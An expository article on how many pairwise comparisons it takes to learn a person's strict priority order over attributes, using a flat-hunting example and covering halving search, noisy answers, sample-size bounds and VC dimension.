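# How many judgements it takes to learn a person's ranked priorities, and what goes wrong when the person makes trade-offs

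## Strict priorities, trade-offs and what one comparison reveals

Lexicographic preferences follow a strict ranking of considerations. The most important consideration on which two alternatives differ decides between them. The name comes from the dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and turns to the second letter only when the first letters match. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, give the example of a computer buyer who takes any Windows machine over any other, then insists on Intel's latest processor, and looks at brand, memory and disk space only to break the ties that remain. Economists, psychologists, marketing researchers and computer scientists study such preferences. Much of their work concerns how a learner, meaning a program or another person, can work out someone's ranking from that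 person's choices, and how many choices this takes.

### Two rules for the same pair of flats

Suppose someone is looking for a flat and cares whether it is safe, quiet, near work and cheap. Each of these *attributes* has only two values here, yes or no. We can describe any flat with four digits, one for each attribute in the order above, using 1 for yes and 0 for no. The flat 1000 is safe but noisy, far from work and expensive, while 0111 is unsafe but quiet, near work and cheap. There are sixteen possible flats, from 0000 to 1111.

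A person with *strict priority* has a *preferred direction* on each attribute (quiet over noisy, say) and a *priority order*, which ranks the attributes from most to least important. To compare two flats, the person goes down the priority order to the first attribute on which they differ and takes the flat with the preferred value there. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, put this formally for strings of 0s and 1s. For flats a and b, find

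diff(a, b) = the smallest i with aᵢ ≠ bᵢ,

and prefer whichever flat has the 1 in that position. They point out that this is the same as reading the strings as binary numbers and taking the larger. With the order safe, quiet, near, cheap, the flat 1000 is the number eight and 0111 is seven, so the safe flat wins. The whole ranking of sixteen flats is just a countdown from 1111 to 0000, with every safe flat above every unsafe one.

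Under the *trade-off rule*, also called an additive preference, each attribute has a weight, and the person prefers the flat whose attributes have the higher total weight. If safe has a weight of 10, quiet 6, near 3 and cheap 2, then 1000 scores 10 and 0111 scores 11. The person therefore prefers the unsafe flat, even though safety has the largest weight.

Sixteen flats form 120 pairs, and with these weights the two rules give different answers only on the pair above. With flatter weights of 7, 6, 5 and 3, they differ on ten pairs. With steeper weights they never differ, which is why *Easier, but Not Easy* (Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav, 2026) treats strict priority as the "large-gap" end of additive preferences. So a person who makes trade-offs can answer nearly every question the same way as a person who does not.

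### Why assume strict priority at all

The most obvious reason to model priorities as a strict order is that some people hold them that way. A parent may refuse to live on an unsafe street however low the rent, and a priority order expresses this simply by putting safety first. This is harder to express with weights, because as the list of attributes grows, enough small advantages may eventually outweigh safety unless someone raises its weight to match. Aggarwal and colleagues describe strict priorities as natural when the important features have no meaningful substitutes.

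Strict priority also requires less judgement from the person. Kohli and Jedidi note that the rule only orders alternatives, so nobody has to decide how much better quiet is than noisy, or whether near is worth half as much as safe. People may have emotional reasons to avoid such trade-offs, and a priority order lets them do so. Bräuning, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2017) call lexicographic preferences a cognitively plausible model of human decisions, though how often people judge this way is an empirical question.

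Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018), in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*, choose lexicographic models partly because these are less expressive than numerical models and so easier to learn, and partly because a program can quickly find the best item under them.

The yes/no attributes in the flat example make strict priority look more reasonable than it sometimes is. "Cheap" implies a cut-off, perhaps a monthly rent below some round figure. If rent to the cent were the top priority instead, saving one cent would outweigh safety, quiet and distance combined, and few tenants would accept that. Finely graded attributes also pose a mathematical problem. Kohli and Jedidi note that no numerical score can represent strict priority over two or more continuously varying attributes, a result known at least since the economist Gérard Debreu's work of 1954. This problem does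 not arise with yes/no attributes.

### Counting the possible orders

Before the learner asks anything, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible priority orders, because any of the four attributes may come first, any of the remaining three second, and so on. For n attributes, there are n! (n factorial) possible orders.

This assumes that the learner knows the preferred directions. That seems fair for safety, but some tenants like a lively street, and some would rather not live near the office. If either direction is possible for each attribute, there are 2ⁿ sets of directions for every order, or n! × 2ⁿ possibilities. For four attributes, that is 24 × 16 = 384. *Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations*, by Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, gives the smallest interesting case, in which two attributes allow two models when the directions are known and eight when they are not.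 With ten attributes, the figures are about 3.6 million and 3.7 billion.

The models counted here all assume that the preferred direction for each attribute stays the same whatever the other attributes are. Booth and colleagues also describe a buyer who wants a yellow laptop but a black desktop, and none of these models fits that buyer.

With four yes/no attributes, strict priority allows only 384 possible rankings of the sixteen flats. A learner who assumes nothing about how the person ranks them has 16! rankings to consider, about 21 trillion. Most of the saving in questions comes from assuming strict priority before asking any, so a wrong assumption does a lot of damage.

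### What one answer reveals

In a *comparison*, the person sees two flats and names the better one. Assume for now that the person always has a preference and reports it correctly. One comparison has two possible answers, so it supplies at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin flip. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) uses this to derive a minimum number of questions for ranking a set of objects, and the same argument applies here. A series of k answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways, so it can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. Four answers allow only 16 outcomes, too few to distinguish 24 orders, so any method that always finds the order must sometimes ask at least five questions. If the directions are also unknown, the minimum is nine, because 2⁸ = 256 is less than the 384 possibilities.

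A question gives a full bit of information only if it splits the remaining possibilities in half. For four attributes, Booth and colleagues suggest a good opening question, which in the flat example is 1100 against 0011. These flats differ on every attribute, so the person's top attribute alone decides the choice. If the person picks 1100, their top attribute is safe or quiet, which leaves 12 of the 24 possible orders; picking 0011 leaves the other 12.

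By contrast, comparing 1000 with 0111 splits the 24 orders unevenly. If the person picks 1000, safety is their top priority and only 6 orders remain, so this answer gives more than one bit. In the other 18 orders the person picks 0111, which rules out only a quarter of the possibilities. If all 24 orders are equally likely, the question yields about 0.81 bits on average, and only this average is limited to one bit.

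Some comparisons reveal nothing about the order of a person's priorities. For example, flats 1100 and 1000 differ only in that the first is quiet. If the learner already knows that the person prefers quiet, the answer is certain in advance. Otherwise, the answer reveals whether the person prefers quiet, which cuts the 384 possibilities to 192, but all 24 orders remain possible. A comparison also reveals nothing about the order if the learner knows the directions and one flat is at least as good as the other on every attribute. For example, 1110 beats 1000 under every order.

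The learner can learn about the order only from a conflict, a pair in which each flat is better on something. The simplest is 1000 against 0100, where choosing the first flat shows only that safe ranks above quiet. In any conflict, the highest-ranked attribute on which the flats differ must favour the chosen flat. Choosing 1000 over 0111 therefore shows that safe ranks above each of the other three attributes, while choosing 0111 shows only that at least one of those three ranks above safe. Attributes on which the flats agree add no information, so a choice between 1011 and 0111 reveals the same thing as a choice between 1000 and 0100.

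If the directions are unknown, even a conflict is hard to interpret. With only safe and quiet, there are eight possible models. If the person picks 1000 over 0100, it may be that safe comes first and the person wants a safe flat, or that quiet comes first and the person prefers noise. Four of the eight models fit this answer, two with safe on top and two with quiet on top, so the answer alone leaves the order as uncertain as before. Once another comparison establishes that the person likes quiet, the same answer shows that safe ranks above quiet.

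These inferences all assume strict priority. The person with weights 10, 6, 3 and 2 picks 0111 over 1000, so the learner concludes that something outranks safety, but the same person also picks 1000 over 0100, 0010 and 0001, which implies that nothing does. No priority order fits all four answers. A learner who asked only three of the four questions would not notice the contradiction.

### Three goals

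The number of judgements needed depends heavily on the learner's goal. *Identification* means knowing the priority order exactly. *Prediction*, a less demanding goal, means getting new comparisons right, and the *prediction error* is the share of them that the learned model gets wrong. Or the learner may only want to pick the best flat from a list.

A learner can predict most choices without identifying the full order, because mistakes low in the order rarely change the answer. Suppose the true order is safe, quiet, near, cheap and the learner has the last two the wrong way round. The learner then gives a wrong answer only when two flats agree on safe and quiet, and one is near but not cheap while the other is cheap but not near. This happens in 4 of the 120 pairs, or 3.3%. Swapping the top two attributes instead gives 16 wrong answers, or 13.3%. With ten attributes, swapping the last two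 affects only one pair in 2,046. A learner aiming at prediction could reasonably stop before settling the order of those two, which identification still requires.

How often the swapped attributes cause errors depends on which comparisons come up. If the person only views flats that are safe and quiet, four flats remain, and the swap gives a wrong answer for one of their six pairs. Fargier and colleagues similarly point out that in recommendation, a mistake among a customer's favourite items matters more than one among items the customer would never buy. Their error measure therefore gives more weight to items people are likely to choose.

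Picking the best flat can take even fewer comparisons. If 1111 is on the list and the directions are known, none are needed. If the list is 1000, 0100 and 0011, two are enough. The person chooses between the first two flats, then between the winner and the third. If 1000 wins both times, the search is over, but six priority orders remain possible because the learner knows only that safe comes first. This method works even if the person does not have strict priorities.

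*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) studies this goal in a different setting, where the person states how many times better one alternative is than another, with some error. Comparing every pair among 15 alternatives takes 105 judgements, many of them about alternatives with no chance of winning. The paper's procedure re-ranks the alternatives after each answer, then usually compares the current leader with the highest-ranked alternative it has not yet been compared with. It can stop once the estimated risk of losing more than 5% by choosing the leader is small enough. In simulations that allowed up to two additional comparisons per alternative after an initial set, stopping this way saved 11% to 36% of these additional comparisons. When the risk estimate ended the questioning, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of runs, just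 under the nominal 10%.

Strict priority also makes a choice easier when the uncertainty is about the options rather than the person. In *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) consider a learner who knows the priority order but has only noisy measurements of each option. When one of two options is better by the same margin on every attribute, measuring the top attribute alone is as efficient as measuring all of them together.

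### Chosen questions and random comparisons

Who picks the pairs also matters. With *chosen questions*, which computer scientists call active learning, the learner designs each comparison based on earlier answers. With *random comparisons*, or passive learning, the pairs come from a source the learner does not control, such as a record of the flats that past tenants viewed side by side.

Of the 120 pairs of flats, 65 contain no conflict when the directions are known, so more than half of uniformly drawn comparisons give no information about the priority order. Jamieson and Nowak found that random comparisons are far less efficient still in a related problem, in which the learner knows the positions of n objects in a space of d dimensions and the person ranks them by distance from an unknown ideal point. Adaptively chosen comparisons identify the ranking after a number proportional to d log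 n on average, whereas random comparisons require almost all of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Their result is about identifying a ranking of objects, not of attributes.

Random comparisons are much less of a problem when the goal is prediction. Schmitt and Martignon study this case with the task of judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants from clues such as whether each is a state capital. The learner sees pairs drawn from an unknown distribution and has to find an order of clues that does almost as well as the best possible one on further pairs from the same distribution. In the flat example, suppose the learner already knows that safe comes first and quiet second, but not whether near outranks cheap. Only 4 of the 120 pairs settle this, so the learner must wait for one of them to come up, whereas a learner who could choose the pair would need only one question. But if later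 comparisons come from the same source, a wrong guess about near and cheap makes only one answer in thirty wrong.

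## Finding the order with chosen questions

A learner who chooses the comparisons can find a priority order in close to the minimum possible number of questions. For n attributes, that minimum is log₂(n!), rounded up, by the same counting argument that gave five questions for four attributes. If the directions are also unknown, the minimum rises by one question per attribute, to n + log₂(n!), rounded up. The minimum grows slowly, and with known directions it is only 22 questions for ten attributes and 62 for twenty.

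Booth and colleagues credit Dombi, Imreh and Vincze's *Learning lexicographic orders* (2007) with showing that about this many questions are enough when the directions are known. In 2010, Booth and colleagues extended the result to unknown directions and to priorities that depend on the values of other attributes. Learning these conditional priorities can take far more questions.

### Halving the candidates

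A learner who knows the directions can find the top attribute by splitting the attributes into two roughly equal groups and describing two flats. One flat has the preferred value on everything in the first group and the worse value on everything in the second, and the other flat is the reverse. As in the choice between 1100 and 0011, the top attribute must be in the group on which the chosen flat has the preferred values. The learner splits that group in half and asks again, until one attribute remains. In every later question, the learner gives both flats the same value on that attribute, so it cannot affect the choice, and searches the rest for the second rank in the same way.

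For a person with the order safe, quiet, near, cheap, the search runs as follows.

| Flats shown | Person picks | What follows | Orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 (safe, cheap) or 0110 (quiet, near) | 1001 | Safe or cheap comes first | 12 |
| 1000 (safe) or 0001 (cheap) | 1000 | Safe comes first | 6 |
| 1100 (quiet) or 1011 (near, cheap), both safe | 1100 | Quiet comes second | 2 |
| 1110 (near) or 1101 (cheap), both safe and quiet | 1110 | Near comes third, cheap last | 1 |

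This person needs only four questions because quiet was alone on its side in the third one. If the person had picked 1011 there, the learner would have needed one more question to decide whether near or cheap came second. Of the 24 orders, 8 take four questions and 16 take five, an average of 4.67. No method has a lower worst case, or a lower average when all 24 orders are equally likely.

With ten attributes, the search can take 25 questions, three more than the minimum. The extra questions come from rounding up to a whole number of questions at each rank. For example, three questions can separate only eight candidates, so finding the top attribute among ten can take a fourth.

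The learner can avoid the loss by treating the problem as sorting. Asking about 1000 and 0100 shows whether safe ranks above quiet, so any method that sorts a list by comparing two items at a time will also sort attributes. Merge insertion sorts ten items in at most 22 comparisons, and *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) lists it among the methods that come close to the minimum number of comparisons. Halving is better for a learner who may stop early, because it finds the top attribute out of ten in four questions and the second in four more. Comparing attributes two at a time takes nine questions to find the top one.

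Both methods depend on choosing each question after hearing the last answer. If the learner has to write the whole questionnaire in advance, it must include a separate question for every pair of attributes, which makes 6 questions for four attributes and 45 for ten. This is because two orders that differ only in their last two attributes lead to different answers only when the flats agree on everything else and conflict on those two, and any two attributes might be the last two.

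Questions that a program invents can also be strange to answer. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) mentions a common objection that people cannot interpret such questions, but argues that they can still save considerable effort. With ten attributes, the first halving question shows two flats that differ in all ten, with five advantages each. Someone who knows that safety comes first can answer quickly, but someone who has never thought about their priorities has a lot to read. Sorting questions change only two attributes at a time, which is a good reason to prefer them when the goal is to learn the full order anyway.

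### When the directions are unknown

If the learner does not know whether this tenant likes quiet streets, the halving questions are ambiguous. Booth and colleagues solve this with one preliminary question per rank. The learner guesses a direction for every attribute, say safe, quiet, near and cheap, and asks the tenant to choose between a flat that matches all the guesses (1111) and one that matches none (0000). The top attribute decides the choice, so if the tenant picks 1111, the guess about that attribute was right, whichever attribute it is, and the learner proceeds as before. Picking 0000 means the guess was wrong, and the learner then reads the halving answers in reverse, placing the top attribute in the group whose flat the tenant turned down.

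The learner needs eight questions for a tenant who has the same order as before but likes a lively street. The worst case is nine. From the first three questions, the learner finds that safety comes first and that the tenant wants a safe flat. For the second rank, the learner asks about 1111 and 1000, and the tenant picks 1000, so the guess about the second attribute was wrong. The next pair is 1100 and 1011, and the tenant picks 1011. Because the guess was wrong, the learner reads this answer in reverse: quiet comes second, and the tenant would rather do without it. With known directions, the same answer would have meant that near or cheap comes second. Two more questions settle the third rank, and the last shows whether the tenant wants a cheap flat.

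| Attributes | Minimum, directions known | Halving search | Minimum, directions unknown | Halving search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 32 | 35 |
| 20 | 62 | 69 | 82 | 89 |

The learner could also settle the directions first by asking one question about each attribute, such as "quiet or noisy, all else equal?" Finding the full order takes the same total number of questions either way. But a learner who only wants the top attribute out of ten and its direction needs 14 questions this way, compared with 5 using Booth and colleagues' method.

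### What wrong answers cost

The halving search cannot recover when a person misreads a question, clicks on the wrong flat or changes their mind. Every question splits the orders that are still possible, so a wrong answer rules out the true order, and later answers cannot reveal the mistake because each one fits some remaining order. For the same reason, the search returns a ranked order even for a person who makes trade-offs.

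An early mistake causes more wrong predictions than a late one. If the person in the first trace gets only the first question wrong, the learner puts safe and quiet in the wrong order. This causes four times as many wrong predictions as getting only the last question wrong, which swaps near and cheap. Longer searches are also more likely to include a mistake. If 5% of answers are wrong, the chance that every answer is correct is 81% for four questions and 28% for 25.

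Information theory puts a price on these errors. If each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a question that splits the possibilities in half no longer yields a full bit. It yields 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the binary entropy of the error rate. When p is 0, H is 0 and the answer is worth one bit. When p is one half, H is 1 and the answer is worth nothing, because the person might as well toss a coin. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares the search to sending a message over a faulty line that flips some of the digits. What the learner wants to know is the message, and each question is one use of the line. To get the same information through, the learner has to multiply the number of questions by at least 1/(1 − H(p)).

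| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at best | Multiplier | Four attributes | Ten attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 21.8 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 30.5 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 8.6 | 41.0 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 | 16.5 | 78.4 |

The last two columns give the approximate minimum number of questions, on average, that a learner who knows the directions needs to be almost certain of the order.

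To get near these numbers, the learner has to stop eliminating orders. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) analyses a method that weights each candidate by how likely it is to be the right one. After each answer, the learner raises the weights of the candidates that fit it and lowers the others, then looks for a question that splits the total weight as evenly as possible. The search ends when one candidate has enough of the weight. Searching a sorted list of n items this way takes about log₂(n)/(1 − H(p)) questions, plus smaller terms. Gu and Xu credit Burnashev and Zigangirov (1974) with the first method to perform this well.

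In the flat example, all 24 orders start with equal weight. If 5% of answers are wrong and the person picks 1001 over 0110, the 12 orders that fit this answer share 95% of the weight and the other 12 share 5%. Suppose the person goes on to give the same four answers as in the first trace. The order safe, quiet, near, cheap then has 78% of the weight, and the five orders that conflict with just one answer have about 4% each. At an error rate of 20%, the leading order would have only 35%.

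At the 5% rate, the learner now has a clear favourite but cannot test it efficiently. No single question sets the favourite against more than two of its five closest rivals, so the best available split is roughly 90 to 10, and the answer will probably just confirm what the learner already believes. Gu and Xu worked out what this checking costs. For sorting a long list of n items, they prove that the number of comparisons is about

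[1/(1 − H(p)) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] × n log₂ n.

The first term accounts for finding the order and the second for checking it. An error may have swapped any two neighbours, so the learner has to test each neighbouring pair separately. At a 10% error rate, the terms are 1.88 and 0.39. The formula describes long lists, so it is only a guide for ten attributes, but it suggests that the minimums in the table are somewhat too low.

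If the learner can assume that the person makes only a few mistakes in total, guarding against them takes fewer questions. With at most one wrong answer among k, each order can produce k + 1 series of answers, one with no mistake and k with one mistake, so 2ᵏ must be at least (k + 1) × n!. This raises the minimum from 5 questions to 8 for four attributes, and from 22 to 27 for ten.

### Why asking again is not enough

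The most obvious defence against errors is to repeat the question until one answer leads by three. If the person errs 20% of the time and the errors are independent, this takes about five repetitions on average and leaves a 1.5% chance of accepting the wrong answer. The formulas with 1 − H(p) also require errors to be independent.

But a tenant who took "near" to mean near the station will take it the same way the second time. A tenant who remembers choosing 1110 over 1101 a minute ago will probably choose it again, if only to be consistent. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls noise persistent when the same question always gets the same answer, and distinguishes it from measurement error, which varies from one attempt to the next. Repeating a question gives no new information when the noise is persistent. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points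 out that repeating a test is pointless or impossible in many applications.

This can make exact identification impossible. Gu and Xu cite a proof that no method can reliably sort a long list when some answers are wrong and the learner may compare each pair of items only once. If two items are neighbours in the true order, comparing them with other items doesn't show which of the two ranks higher. Only the direct comparison can show that, and if the person gets it wrong, no other comparison can correct the error.

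The learner can use different pairs of flats to test the same two attributes. For example, it can test whether near outranks cheap by asking about 1110 and 1101, 1010 and 1001, 0110 and 0101, or 0010 and 0001. A person with strict priorities should answer all four the same way. With ten attributes there are 256 such pairs. Asking again with a different pair should catch many slips of attention, since the person cannot just repeat a remembered answer. It will not catch a misunderstanding of "near", which affects every version of the question.

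Another option is to use a model of the person that allows for mistakes. *Active Machine Learning for Consideration Heuristics* (Dzyabura and Hauser, 2011) applied this approach in a web survey of 872 respondents for an American car manufacturer. Respondents saw descriptions of cars and said whether they would consider buying each one. The program assumed that people screen cars by strict requirements on 53 features, such as particular brands or body types, which allows about 9 × 10¹⁵ possible rules. After each answer, it took under a second to update the probabilities of the requirements, allowing for mistakes, and pick the next car that was expected to leave the least uncertainty. The chosen questions revealed people's rules better than questions based on the cars on the market.

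Their survey would not have found a priority order, however, because people could only answer "consider" or "reject". Suppose a tenant considers only flats that are both safe and quiet. The tenant accepts 1100 and rejects both 1000 and 0100, but these answers don't show whether safe or quiet matters more. Dzyabura and Hauser acknowledge that such answers cannot distinguish a lexicographic rule from a plain list of requirements. Finding the order requires people to compare or rank alternatives.

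Other designs limit the harm in different ways. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that allows a fixed number of past answers to be wrong and chooses questions that stay informative despite those errors. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) tries to prevent errors by building questions that people can answer confidently and avoiding pairs that are too similar in value. In *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with an Almost Optimal Query Complexity*, Ailon (2012) treats the person's answers as fixed, even if they are circular, and looks for the ranking that contradicts as few of them as possible, rather than for a true order. By choosing pairs adaptively, the learner can come within any chosen percentage of the fewest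 possible contradictions. The number of answers needed grows only slightly faster than n, although there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.

Chosen questions can lose their advantage if people are inconsistent enough. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) compared chosen questions with random ones on simulated people who make moral choices, such as which patient should get a kidney. When people erred mostly on close calls, one of the two methods for choosing questions still learned faster than random questioning. When people's underlying preferences varied from one answer to the next, chosen questions helped only if the variation was small. When preferences changed drastically partway through and there were many features, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on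 answers that no longer applied. The simulations do not show how often real people are this unstable. A tenant who works out what matters while answering would be a milder case, and the early answers, where mistakes do the most harm, would be affected first.

### Recent systems and questions written by language models

Most recent work on adaptive questioning learns weights, ratings or general profiles rather than strict priority orders. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek call their procedure "Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons", but "lexicographic" refers to the order in which it goes through the pairs, and it treats the person's preferences as numerical. One of their results still supports the direct questions used in sorting. Once the learner has chosen two alternatives to tell apart, comparing them reduces the uncertainty about them more than any other single question. They also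 found that re-ranking the alternatives after each answer helps most when there are many alternatives and the learner can ask only a few questions.

The usual way to pick a question is still a version of halving. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) defines the expected information gain of a set of questions as the uncertainty before asking minus the average uncertainty after the answers, and picks questions greedily to maximise it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows a person two movements and asks which is better. When it chooses them by information gain, it tends to show movements that differ on the features it has yet to learn about, much as the halving search holds already ranked attributes equal.

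Some systems ask fewer questions by using what they know about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) picks which of 15 criteria to ask about next. One of its strategies chooses the criterion with the most uncertain answer, and another chooses the one that reveals most about the rest. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) starts from a set of AI personas instead of treating every set of answers as equally likely. The same idea would help with priority orders. If most tenants put safety first, the 24 orders are not equally likely, and a learner that uses this fact needs fewer questions on average, though not in the worst case.

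*VISTA* (2026) applies this approach to surveys about people's values and adds a stopping rule. The questioning ends when the best remaining question is expected to give less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best question at the start, so some people answer more questions than others.

Language models can also write the questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a model the task, a list of possible preference profiles with their probabilities, and the earlier questions and answers, then asks it for the question that would best reveal the user's preferences. In *PrefDisco* (2025), models must find out which value of each attribute a user wants and how much each attribute matters, for example whether a patient cares more about empathy or technical detail. This is close to learning directions and priorities,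 except that each attribute's importance is a weight rather than a rank.

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing a model its earlier questions helped it avoid repeating itself. However, this could make the results worse for a model without special training, because its new questions were different but not useful. To find a priority order, a program could run the halving search and decide which attributes go on each side, leaving only the wording to the model.

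A model can also ask open questions, whose answers can carry more than one bit. If a tenant with ten attributes to consider answers "What matters most to you?" with "safety", that answer can replace up to four comparisons. The tenant could even write down the whole order at once, but it may not match the choices they would make. Dzyabura and Hauser report that asking people to state their own rules has had mixed success, because respondents often went on to choose products with features they had called unacceptable. Direct questions can work better in smaller steps. Netzer and Srinivasan had people divide a fixed number of points between two attributes at a time, with the pairs chosen adaptively, and found that this substantially improved predictions of preferences for cameras with 12 attributes and laptops with 14. A compromise is to ask for the whole order and then check each pair of neighbours,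 which takes only three comparisons for four attributes and nine for ten.

Conversations with a language model may also change the priorities the learner is trying to measure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had people advise on real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to accept a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who likes the current one. Interacting with a language model temporarily shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns. The effect may be smaller for short questions about flats, since answering them is different from advising on a dilemma. A learner could test for it by repeating a few of the comparisons on another day in plain, fixed wording.

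## Learning the order from random comparisons and past choices

A tenant who has viewed flats for months has already made many comparisons, and a learner may have to work from those instead of asking new questions. With ten attributes and unknown directions, about 500 such random comparisons let a learner be 95% sure of getting at least 95% of further comparisons right. Finding the whole order can take thousands of random comparisons, while the halving search needs at most 35 chosen questions.

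### A guarantee with two allowances

A learner who cannot pick the pairs can never be certain of success, because the same uninformative pair might come up every time. The usual guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least 1 − d, the learned order gets at most a share e of new comparisons wrong. Here d allows for the chance that the whole sample is misleading, and e allows for rare pairs that even a good sample may miss. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this probably approximately correct learning in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) and credit the idea to Valiant (1984). The learner doesn't need to know how the pairs arise, but each draw must be independent and new pairs must come from the same source as the old ones.

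Suppose the tenant has strict priorities and answers correctly. The learner can then settle on any order that fits every answer so far. This fails only if a bad order, meaning one with a prediction error above e, happens to fit them all. A bad order fits one random comparison with probability at most 1 − e, and m of them with probability at most (1 − e)ᵐ. If there are N possible orders, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N(1 − e)ᵐ. To keep this below d, it is enough to have

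m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/d)) / e.

For ten attributes with unknown directions, N is about 3.7 billion and ln N is 22.0. With e and d both at 5%, ln(1/d) adds 3.0, and dividing the sum by 0.05 gives 501 comparisons. If the learner knows the directions, 363 are enough.

The number of comparisons needed depends much more on the permitted error than on the permitted chance of failure. Halving the permitted error to 2.5% doubles the number from 501 to about 1,000, but cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 1% adds only 32 to the 501.

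The gap between 501 and 35 arises because random comparisons are slow to eliminate the last bad orders. A well-chosen question removes about half of the remaining orders. But an order that is wrong on 5% of pairs survives a random comparison 19 times out of 20, however many comparisons the learner has already seen.

The learner can also take pairs as they arrive at random but ask only about those on which the remaining orders disagree. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) describes this method and reports that it can reduce the number of answers exponentially. This requires that the pairs on which the remaining models disagree become rare quickly enough as those models get closer to the true one. The learner still has to wait for informative pairs to come up.

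### Measuring variety instead of counting orders

The formula counts every order as a separate risk, even though many orders give almost the same answers. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures the variety of answers instead. It is the size of the largest set of comparisons that a class of models can answer in every possible way. A set of three comparisons has eight possible patterns of answers, so it qualifies only if each pattern comes from at least one model in the class.

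Such a set is hard to learn from, because the answers to some of its comparisons give no information about the rest. Suppose the directions are unknown and the tenant only compares flats that differ on a single attribute. With ten attributes, there are ten such comparisons. A learner who has seen the answers to five of them has to guess the other five, and on average will get half of those guesses wrong, or a quarter of all ten comparisons.

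Schmitt and Martignon prove that the VC dimension of priority orders with free directions is exactly n, the number of attributes. Counting the orders gives a looser upper bound of log₂(n! × 2ⁿ), which allows a dimension of up to 31 for ten attributes.

The dimension is at least n. In the flat example, four pairs compare 1111 with 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110. Each answer reveals one direction, and the directions can vary independently, so any pattern of answers is possible.

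Schmitt and Martignon show that the dimension cannot exceed n by rewriting each priority order as a set of weights. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each attribute outweighs all those below it combined, and a minus sign reverses an attribute's preferred direction. So if priority orders can produce every possible set of answers to some comparisons, trade-off rules can too. Trade-off rules with n weights can do this for at most n comparisons, so the same limit applies to priority orders.

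The reason is a generalised version of a circular preference. Someone who takes 1000 over 0100 and 0100 over 0010 must also take 1000 over 0010, so these three comparisons allow only six patterns of answers instead of eight. Any comparison can be written as a list of n differences, with +1 where only the first flat has the attribute, −1 where only the second has it, and 0 where they agree. Any n + 1 such lists can be multiplied by numbers, not all zero, so that they add up to zero in every position. Suppose a person picks the first flat wherever that number is positive and the second wherever it is negative. If a set of weights fitted these choices, multiplying each comparison's weighted difference by its number and adding the results would give a total greater than zero. But that total must be zero because the lists cancel, so no weights fit.

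With known directions, the dimension is at least n − 1. Schmitt and Martignon's example amounts to comparing safe with each of the other n − 1 attributes in turn. Any selection of the others may outrank safe, so every pattern of answers is possible. They point out that this lower bound cannot be raised for up to three attributes, and the argument about sums extends this to any number. If we add the pair 1111 and 0000, whose answer is now fixed, to any n comparisons, the n + 1 comparisons must again rule out some pattern of answers.

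Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the number of comparisons needed in terms of the VC dimension v. It lies between

C₁ × (v + ln(1/d)) / e and C₂ × (v ln(1/e) + ln(1/d)) / e,

where C₁ and C₂ are fixed constants. For priority orders, v is n, so twice as many attributes require roughly twice as many comparisons. The counting formula grows a little faster, because ln(n!) grows like n ln n. It is still the more useful of the two for a concrete number, since the theorem does not specify the constants.

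### Why the exact order takes so much longer

Where the remaining errors lie depends on how the flats are drawn. Suppose half of all flats have each attribute, independently of the others, and each comparison draws two flats at random. The two flats differ on the top attribute half the time, and when they do, that attribute decides the comparison. The second attribute decides a quarter of comparisons, the third an eighth, and so on. The top five attributes together decide about 97%.

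A comparison shows which of two neighbouring attributes, at ranks k and k + 1, is more important only if three things happen. The flats must agree on the k − 1 attributes above them, which has probability 2^−(k−1). They must differ on both attributes, which has probability 1/4. Each flat must have the advantage on one of the two, which happens half the time when they differ on both. Multiplying these gives 2^−(k+2). One comparison in 8 separates the top two attributes, but only one in 2,048 separates the last two of ten. (The earlier figure of one in 2,046 left out comparisons between identical flats.)

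If the learner knows the directions, it needs one such comparison for each neighbouring pair of attributes, and it can work out the order from the bottom up. The flats in the comparison that separates the ninth and tenth attributes agree on everything else, so the answer shows which of the two ranks higher. The flats in the comparison that separates the eighth and ninth may also differ on the tenth, but the tenth ranks below the ninth, so it cannot have decided the choice. The answer therefore shows that the eighth ranks above the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each higher pair.

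For ten attributes, collecting all nine comparisons takes about 2,450 random draws on average, and about 6,200 draws give a 95% chance of having them all. The table assumes known directions, and its last column also assumes evenly split attributes.

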